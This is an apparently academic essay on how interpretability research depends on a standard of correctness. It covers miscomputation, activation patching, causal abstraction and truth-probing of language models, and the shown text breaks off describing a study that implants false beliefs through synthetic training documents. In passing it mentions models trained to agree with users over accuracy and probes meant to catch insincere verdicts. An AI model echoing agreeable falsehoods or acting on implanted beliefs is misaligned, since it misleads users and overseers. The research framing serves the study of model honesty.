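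Marr's example was a cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the items or on whether the customer pays for them in one pile or two. Marr held that these conditions pick out addition. Written as equations, though, all four also hold of the column rule. The column rule is excluded because the totals stand for real money. A register that used it would charge nothing for two items at 5 each, since 5 and 5 make 10 and it keeps only the 0. A customer who paid for them separately would hand over 10. So even here the mathematics doesn't set the standard without some account of what the device is for.

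### Miscomputation

If a system has a function, we don't have to choose between saying that it adds badly and saying that it computes something else. Chris Tucker, in *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018), separates what a system computes from what it should compute, and holds that it miscomputes when it computes in a way it shouldn't. Our network computes the column rule on all 10,000 pairs. If its function is to add, it also miscomputes on the 6,975 pairs where the column rule and addition differ. We can establish that it computes the column rule without settling whether it miscomputes.

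Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero, in *Miscomputation* (2013), classify errors by where they arise, from the specification of a task to the running of a program on a machine. They argue that malfunction, as philosophers of technology usually understand it, is only one type of error. A network could give 85 for 36 + 59 because a faulty chip corrupted a number in its memory. It could also give 85 because the answer key used in training left out the carries, in which case it learned exactly what the engineers taught it. An examiner would mark both answers wrong, but they have different causes and need different repairs.

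### Training for prediction and then for helpfulness

Engineers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful. Suppose a model's training text usually names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the model gives that answer. If the model's function comes from the first stage, "Sydney" is a success because it is the likely continuation. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses the doubt that this stage could give a model any function concerned with the world, since predicting missing words only relates words to other words. Training on human ratings is more promising, because raters can reward a model for matching its answers to the facts. By that standard, "Sydney" is a failure if the raters know that the capital is Canberra.

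*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares such changes to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and is now a toy. On the historical view, a model can likewise acquire functions it didn't have when it only predicted text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* keeps both kinds of function, treating prediction as the immediate one and the broader goals that prediction serves as ultimate ones.

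On Cummins's account, the order of training doesn't matter. The parts that produce "Sydney" contribute to the model's capacity to predict text and interfere with its capacity to answer questions truthfully. At Marr's computational level, whether "Sydney" is a success depends on whether we specify the task as continuing text or answering the question. So "Sydney" can be a success or a failure under each theory, and under the historical view, which one it is depends on what the engineers and raters actually rewarded.

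Critics can object that raters did not reward the same thing consistently. They may sometimes prefer an accurate answer and sometimes an agreeable one. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital, a part that makes the model agree does what raters rewarded in some cases but fails by the standard they applied in others. Harding, a philosopher at Stanford, adds that it is unclear whether what a model picks up from examples in its prompt counts as the relevant kind of learning, and that selection also operates on whole models, since companies and users abandon the less successful ones.

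A defender can reply that organs have several functions too, and that what raters rewarded is a historical fact, whatever researchers wish the raters had rewarded. But this means a part can work perfectly and still make an answer false. For example, training favoured GPT-4's tendency to produce likely sentences, and that tendency led to wrong answers when the sentence hidden in a cipher was unlikely. A standard that doesn't depend on the observer may therefore be quite different from truth.

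The usual objection to Cummins is that the function depends on which capacity interests the analyst. Williams and colleagues accept something like this for networks in general. They doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and think the best division depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. But researchers' interests don't determine what they find. People studying how Haiku adds and people studying how it dates journal citations would both find that its feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes a final 5. Their interests do matter when they decide what counts as failure. For someone studying how a model imitates a struggling pupil, 85 might be the right output.

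### Vehicles, contents and Harding's three conditions

Representations, which have both a vehicle and a content, raise the same problem. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" for both, so that a "Paris feature" might be either something in the network or the city itself. Only the content can be true or false, but the vehicle is what affects the rest of the network. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. A thermostat set to 70 degrees will switch on the heating if it registers 60, even if the room is really at 75, so the reading explains the heating whether or not it is accurate.

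Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of a model's input:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform a task.
- The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict words' parts of speech from the activations. If *Z* is the part of speech and *h* the activations, the information is

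*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the part of speech and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. To test for use, researchers reduce this information, disturb other information as little as possible, and see whether the model's output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, they push the activations for "waltzes" towards "noun". If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

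The possibility of error has to be a separate condition for representation because information alone doesn't provide it. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is certain to be so, given the state. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent.

Harding's tests for use and misrepresentation require someone to grade the model's output, but researchers could learn much of what they want to know without grading. Her framework includes an intervention that pushes activations towards any chosen label, true or false. Researchers could push the activations for a noun towards "verb", predict how the output should change if the model treats the word as a verb, and check. If the prediction held, it would be evidence of what the activations stand for. Researchers would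 need the word's true part of speech only to add that the activations misrepresented it.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the condition about misrepresentation. Harding expects misrepresentation to explain a system's failures. Yetman objects that an accurate map of Toronter will reliably lead people astray if they line up its compass backwards, and that a map with only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation support behaviour that stays stable under slight changes in conditions, whether the behaviour succeeds or fails. This suits the symmetry principle well. The examples show that a map's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. But Yetman can't describe them without calling one map accurate and the other mostly inaccurate, so they don't show that anything could be a map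 without being capable of error.

A standard of success can also help to decide what a state represents. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models' activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours themselves. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding that the models represent colours, because such correspondences are easy to find. This one might arise only because people's use of colour words also mirrors the colours, in which case the models may represent nothing beyond the words. He argues that a correspondence gives a state its content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. Whether the models represent colours therefore depends partly on what the task is, which again raises the question of which stage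 of training set it.

### Egan's alternative

Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), offers a way around these disputes. She argues that the essential part of a computational theory is its description of a mechanism as computing a mathematical function, and that claims about what the mechanism's states represent in the world are a gloss, which theorists add to show how the computation helps with the task that interests them. Marr, for example, described an early stage of vision as applying a mathematical operation to patterns of light. In our surroundings this helps to find the edges of objects, so theorists say the resulting states represent edges. The mechanism would compute the same function in surroundings where it picked out something else, but the gloss would be different.

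The trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network fits this account well. An observer could also describe the network as telling the time on a 113-hour clock, but the trigonometry would be the same without that description.

Kripke's question can still arise about the mathematics. A real network computes cosines only approximately, so saying that it computes them ignores small departures. An exact description of everything the network does would ignore nothing, but it would be no more illuminating than the list of 10,000 outputs. Researchers can measure how far a network departs from a simple function without holding that it ought to compute that function, so the simpler description doesn't bring back a standard for the network to meet. Astronomers likewise treat a planet's orbit as an ellipse and measure the planet's departures from it without regarding them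 as mistakes.

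## How the right answer enters experiments that locate causes inside a model

Researchers usually find out which parts of a language model produced an output by copying activations from one run of the model into another and seeing how the output changes. They do not need to know the right answer to do this, but most of them use it to choose a task, select prompts and measure the change. They could drop some of these uses without losing anything, but others limit what the experiment explains.

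### Activation patching

The technique is called activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. In the corrupted run, they change the part of the prompt that matters, for instance by replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and record the output. In the patched run, they reuse the corrupted prompt but overwrite one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters to the choice between Paris and Rome.

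The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to corrupt this prompt is to change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right word.

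A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and rises to 2 when researchers restore the activation of one attention head. The normalised effect of that head is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

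Restoring this one head takes the model three quarters of the way back to its original preference. An effect of 0 would mean the head made no difference, and a negative effect would mean it pushed the model toward "John".

Patching can only reveal parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching will find components that distinguish the two leaders, but it will miss any that make the model name a country, since both prompts should be completed with a country.

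The direction of the patch also matters, because a researcher who tries only one direction could conclude that an important component is irrelevant. If the output needs two components working together, restoring only one in the corrupted run won't recover the behaviour, but disrupting either in the clean run will break it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one will recover the behaviour, but disrupting one won't break it.

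### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the "name mover" heads, copies the remaining name to the output. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

They tested the circuit by replacing the activations of the attention heads outside it with averages over similar sentences containing three different names, which preserves the grammar but removes the clue about which name is repeated. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This measures circuit faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit, run on its own, reproduces the whole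 model's behaviour. It doesn't measure whether a model's stated reasons are faithful.

Surprisingly, some heads in the circuit consistently lowered the score of the right name, and when Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their job. The second result complicates the definition of a cause as something that would change the output if it were changed. The name movers supply the name in an ordinary run, but removing them barely affects the result. The definition still works if researchers hold the backup heads at their ordinary activations while removing the name movers, but they have to know about the backups first.

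### Where correctness comes in

Researchers rely on the right answer when they choose and define a task, before they patch anything. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because an intelligible procedure solves it, and they defined it as predicting the indirect object. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, hold that a model should generally perform a task well for a mechanistic analysis of it to be meaningful. This makes sense for studying how models add. GPT-2 small got none of their addition problems right, so it is a poor model in which to look for a method of addition, although its wrong answers also have causes.

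Researchers may also discard the prompts that a model gets wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of patching, where the clean input yields the correct prediction and the corrupted input makes the model predict incorrectly. "Incorrectly" is misleading, because a model that places the Colosseum in Rome has answered the corrupted prompt correctly. "Rome" is wrong only as an answer to the clean prompt, which asks about the Eiffel Tower.

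Discarding errors can hide the components that contribute to them. In the experiments by Halawi and colleagues, removing the heads that copied wrong labels made little difference when the labels were correct, so anyone who had studied only prompts with correct labels would have had no reason to notice those heads. Some studies do include errors: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the indirect-object task precisely because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time. The figures probably differ mainly because the right name can score higher than the other name but lower than a word such as "the".

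Zhang and Nanda also kept the prompts that the model answered incorrectly. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, was right on only 49% of their factual prompts. If it puts the Eiffel Tower in London, patching can still show which components raise the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome". That is useful to someone who wants to repair the model, but it doesn't explain why the model answered "London".

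The normalised effect requires two words to compare, but it doesn't depend on which of them is right. If researchers subtract the score of "Mary" from that of "John" instead, the three values in the example above become −3, 1 and −2, and the normalised effect is still (−2 − 1) / (−3 − 1) = 0.75. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) even counts a patch as more successful the further it pushes the model towards the wrong name.

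Averaging over many prompts can hide a model's mistakes. Suppose the model's logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) is 4 on one prompt and −2 on another, which it gets wrong. The average is 1. A circuit that scored 1 on both prompts would have the same average, so it would appear to match the model perfectly even though it gets the second prompt right. Researchers who want to explain the model's mistakes therefore have to compare the circuit with the model prompt by prompt.

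### Measures that use the model's own output

Researchers don't need the answer key if they compare the word the model predicts in the clean run with the word it predicts in the corrupted run. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines the patching metrics this way. When the model is right about both prompts, these words match the answer key, so many published results would not change.

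Experiments on the model's errors could give different results. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to write prompts that would make it fail. In one, John and Mary go to a store, a second sentence mentions Mary again, and the prompt breaks off as John hands over some milk. Both names now occur twice, and the model preferred the wrong name, "John", on 23% of such prompts. A researcher could take a run with this error as the clean run and look for the activations that restore "John". This would explain the mistake by the same procedure used for a right answer.

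Another approach compares the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*w*) is the probability that the clean run gives to a word *w*, and *Q*(*w*) is the probability that another run gives to it, the divergence is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) log(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*))

where the sum covers all words. It is zero when the two runs give identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. The effect of a patch is the amount by which it reduces the divergence from the clean run.

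These measures suit different questions. Suppose a head raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount because the context calls for a person's name. Its effect cancels out of the logit difference, but can show up in the divergence if the corrupted prompt disturbs the head. Researchers can reasonably leave this head out when explaining why the model scored Mary above John, but they need to include it when explaining why the model predicted a name at all.

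| Measure | What researchers compare | Needs the right answer? | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with an answer key | Scores of the right word and a chosen wrong word | Yes | What favours the right word over the wrong one |
| Logit difference with the model's own answers | Scores of the words it predicts in the clean and corrupted runs | No | Why it gave one answer rather than the other |
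| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Probabilities of all words in two runs | No | Any difference in what the model expects next |
| Circuit error | Final answers of the circuit and the full model | No | Which parts are enough to reproduce its answers, mistakes included |

Similar choices arise in scoring whole circuits. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different things: how well a circuit performs the task, and how closely it matches the model. They start from the fraction

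*f* = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component disabled. It has the same form as the normalised effect. A circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right name may well outperform the full model and reach, say, *f* = 1.2. On their performance score this counts in the circuit's favour. On their distance score, which adds up |1 − *f*| over circuits of many sizes, it counts as an error of 0.2. They recommend the distance score for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour.

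Even the distance score depends on an answer key, which determines the two words it compares. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the score as measuring whether a circuit has the "same strength of preference for the correct answer" as the full model. The score therefore doesn't account for a third word that the model prefers to both.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

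Patching can show which components matter without showing what they compute. To find that out, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. They match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then make corresponding changes to both. If the paired changes always have the same effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had for another input. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with the school method of addition, where the carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. They then run the language model on 17 + 25, replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, and check whether the model also gives 32. Interchange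 intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

The network passes this test by giving a wrong sum, so the score doesn't directly depend on correctness. Correctness enters through the choice of algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats an algorithm as a hypothesis about how to solve a task, so its definition requires the algorithm's output to equal the right answer for every input when nobody is intervening.

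An algorithm that is always right cannot exactly match a network that is sometimes wrong. Mueller and colleagues avoid this mismatch by removing every example in which the model answers either of the original problems incorrectly. A practical reason is that a model that can't work out 17 + 25 is unlikely to give 32 after the intervention, wherever it stores the carry. But a high score then shows only that the algorithm describes the model's successes. Mueller and colleagues suggest explaining failures as a possible extension.

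The mathematical definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a correct algorithm. A network might answer 85 to 36 + 59 because it keeps only the last digit of each column's total. Researchers could test that rule as the algorithm. They would require it to match the network's outputs, right or wrong, and the interventions would work the same way.

Choosing a correct algorithm doesn't guarantee a good score, either. Llama 3.1 8B got 96% of the benchmark's addition problems right. But when Mueller and colleagues searched for the activations that best fit the carry, interchange intervention accuracy reached only 65% at the best layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, it reached 35%. This agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' evidence that models add by combining many rules of thumb.

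### When many explanations pass the same tests

Even if an algorithm scored perfectly, others might fit too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

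They found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in more than 500 ways on average, giving over 45,000 explanations in all. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Larger networks had more explanations, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

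The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only over where in the network it runs. They also acknowledge that language models differ greatly from these tiny networks. But although they fixed the behaviour, the type of explanation and the standard of success for each network, many candidate explanations still met that standard.

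Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result. To find an algorithm in a network, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually use only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not transform them in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task. Their proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that the network's activations preserve all the information in its input.

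Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task on untrained language models with random weights, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even though the models couldn't solve the task. The maps between the models and the algorithm were neural networks, trained to make the model's output agree with the algorithm's. A powerful enough map can perform the computation that the experiment attributes to the model. The maps had also partly memorised their training examples, and accuracy was low on names that weren't in those examples.

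Some results that seem to conflict are answers to different questions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit and found that its 87% score depended on how Wang and colleagues had disabled the rest of the model. Disabling individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, lowered it. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

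Miller and colleagues found the same problem in a tiny model whose program they knew, because an engineer had written it and converted it into a network. The model reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Overwriting this connection with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests that it isn't part of the circuit. But overwriting it with zeros makes the model fail, which suggests that it is essential. Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of disabling components partly determines the task. The connection belongs in the circuit only if keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

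Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They distinguish validating an explanation, by showing that an intervention had the predicted effect, from identifying it, which requires reasons to think that only this mechanism would have produced that effect. For instance, a patch might work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. None of the 30 papers they audited had a section devoted to these assumptions, and between 19 and 26, depending on how strictly they counted, offered a successful test instead.

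That audit covered only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, where nobody would expect to find a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu's closer look at ten papers is better evidence. None had such a section, but six discussed some of the assumptions. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common the problem is. Their distinction still holds, and the results from Méloux and colleagues show why it matters, since all of those thousands of explanations had passed their tests.

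### What breaks the tie

Davidson's interpreter also begins with several interpretations that fit the evidence, and chooses between them by presuming that the speaker is mostly right. If researchers likewise preferred the explanation on which the model reasons correctly, they still couldn't choose between the candidates for the "exclusive or" network, because every candidate gives the right answer on every input. For the untrained language models, the same preference would have led them to credit a random network with solving the task, because its match with a correct algorithm was perfect.

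Simple maps do better in the second case. With linear maps, Sutter and colleagues came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved during training roughly as the model's own performance did. They are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but admit that they can't justify this formally. Some information in networks does seem to have a more complicated form, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow to gain accuracy.

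Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation, and they ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation merely because it needs one more component.

New evidence can sometimes decide between explanations when simplicity can't. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An explanation that credits the wrong input passes the formal test for causal abstraction, but it makes false predictions when the inputs differ. The new names in the indirect-object experiment exposed the memorised map in a similar way. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to two iron filings, one of them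 magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

Scientists ordinarily prefer things like linear maps, small circuits and success on new inputs. Astronomers have similar preferences without presuming that planets are rational. A follower of Davidson could reply that preferring simple theories that predict well is itself a norm of rationality. That is true, but the norm applies to how researchers reason about the model and leaves open whether the model reasons well.

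The addition results suggest that evidence can outweigh a preference for simple explanations, even if that preference may favour correct algorithms because textbook methods tend to be short. The school method is always right and simpler than a large collection of rules of thumb, yet it predicted the effects of interventions on Llama poorly. For a network that answers 85 to 36 + 59, the simplest description that fits is the column rule, which gives the wrong sum.

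After all this, several explanations may remain. Williams and colleagues doubted that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and some results support them. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into features, haven't found a single correct division, if one exists. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, and many of the larger one's features could be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's. Mueller and colleagues found such features no better than individual neurons for locating an algorithm's variables.

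Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. A researcher who wants only to predict or control a model can use whichever explanation is convenient. But most rival explanations of a network are not equivalent in this way, because they predict different results for some intervention that nobody has tried yet.

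Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only what all the surviving explanations have in common. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, researchers can say that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Lewis made a similar suggestion about rival interpretations of Karl, though researchers studying a network can keep running experiments to rule out rivals. For addition, studies of features in Haiku and neurons in Llama both found parts that track the last digit of the sum. Because the two studies divided their networks up so differently, that finding is less likely to be a product of either method.

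## Whether probes find what a model believes or what is true

In circuit experiments, researchers use the right answer mostly to choose prompts and measure effects. Researchers who look for a model's beliefs rely on the right answer more. They usually train a truth probe to tell true sentences from false ones, then take its output on a new sentence as evidence of what the model believes. But truth and belief are different, and it isn't obvious that a probe trained on one can measure the other.

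### Training a probe on true and false sentences

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country" and label each one true or false. They give each sentence to the model and record the model's activations at the last word, when it has processed the whole sentence. The probe receives only these activations, which are numbers, and not the sentence. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities are close to the labels, and leaves the model unchanged.

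In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using 6,084 sentences about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it worked on subjects it hadn't been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and got accuracies between 69% and 88% on the six subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that a single direction in a model's activations roughly separates true statements from false ones.

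Researchers label the sentences from their own knowledge, without querying the model. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only if the researchers labeled the sentence correctly. One sentence in the collection says that humans have five senses, which is debatable. Researchers also have to leave out any sentence they can't label, such as the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, though they may most want to know the model's opinion on such questions.

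Training a probe on labels for whether sentences are true can penalise it for reading the model's beliefs perfectly. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 sentences and wrong about the other 10. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match 90 of the labels. If some other pattern in the activations happened to match 95, training would favour that pattern. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are the opposite of what he thinks.

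### Using consistency instead of labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. They worried that models trained to imitate people would repeat human errors, and that people would eventually be unable to check what models say. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

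The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record the activations for both versions. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. The probe then gives a probability *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

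(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right term is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

Averaged over five models, these probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd wrong answers before the questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have represented the right answer to some questions it got wrong. However, putting correct answers before the questions had a similar effect,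 so the strangeness of the prompt may have caused the drop.

Burns and colleagues used correct answers at one point in the experiment, to decide which of the probe's two groups of statements to label true. The loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so training doesn't settle this. They chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. They also describe a way to label the groups without correct answers. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it falls into must be the false one. This assumes that the model handles "and" properly, but nobody has to know which of the two statements is true. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about coherence in general, which can be checked without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number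 of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but we can still check that a model doesn't represent it as both.

### What happened when researchers added "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's collection contained few negated sentences, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested probes trained on the other subjects, then trained new probes on those subjects plus the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies.

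| Layer of the model | Accuracy on scientific facts | Accuracy on negated facts | Negated facts, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would also score about 50%, because it would label every negated sentence false. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the original right, and would score below 20%. The actual results fall between these scores, which suggests that the probes responded partly to the sentence without its "not". The property they detected matched the truth only on the kind of sentence they were trained on.

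The consistency method did no better on these sentences, with accuracies between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probe gave average probabilities of about 0.97 and 0.99 to sentences without a negation and about 0.04 and 0.01 to sentences with one. The loss is very low in these layers because the two probabilities add up to about 1 and neither is near 0.5, but the probe separated the sentences by negation, not by truth, even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

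Preparing the data better might fix this particular failure, but any property that a statement either has or lacks will satisfy the consistency condition. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question and finds the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

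Probes trained with labels have the same weakness for a different reason. Among sentences that researchers can label with confidence, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are easy to verify online, the ones scientists accept and the ones most Westerners believe. Researchers can easily add negated sentences to the training set, but to separate truth from general acceptance they would need true sentences that few people accept, which are the hardest to label.

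### The model's own verdicts as labels

More recent probes are more robust. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested simple probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief. In large models, the probes were highly accurate and moderately coherent, and training them on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Pushing activations along these directions reliably changed the models' behavior, so the directions also met the criterion of use. Results were especially good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts that define a belief by its role.

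Evidence that the model uses the direction is better than probe accuracy alone, because it shows that the direction affects behaviour. But pushing a model along a direction that represented "people commonly say this" would presumably change its behaviour too. Such evidence can rule out properties that don't affect the model's output, but it can't distinguish truth from other properties that do.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how negation affects probes in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They had models propose answers to questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. They scored each probe by how often it gave a correct answer a higher value than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on "Is the proposed answer correct?" scored 0.815 but fell to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?". They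 then compared activations for the same answer under different instructions and found that the differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. When they removed those directions, the same probe scored 0.802 on the negated question. So at least some failures with negation occur because the probe mixes up the model's judgement with the form in which the model has to express it.

Jang and colleagues found those directions without labels, but they used the answer key to train the probe. In one variation, they trained it on the model's own ordinary verdicts instead, and it still recovered those verdicts when the negated question led the model to express the opposite judgement. This variation comes closest to measuring what a model believes without using the correct answers. If a model ordinarily accepted 85 as the sum of 36 and 59, the probe would be trained with that answer labelled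 "correct". However, researchers have to trust the model's ordinary verdicts, so the method offers no protection if those verdicts are insincere.

### Implanting false beliefs

A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true could be detecting either what the model believes or what is true. These possibilities predict different results only when the model's belief is false. Researchers can distinguish them by giving the model a false belief and checking whether the probe classifies the false statement as true.

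Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to absurd physics, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They tried three ways of implanting each one:

- They gave the model a prompt written to be as convincing as possible, leaving the network unchanged.
- They edited the internal numbers associated with the claim.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks from a world where the claim is true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

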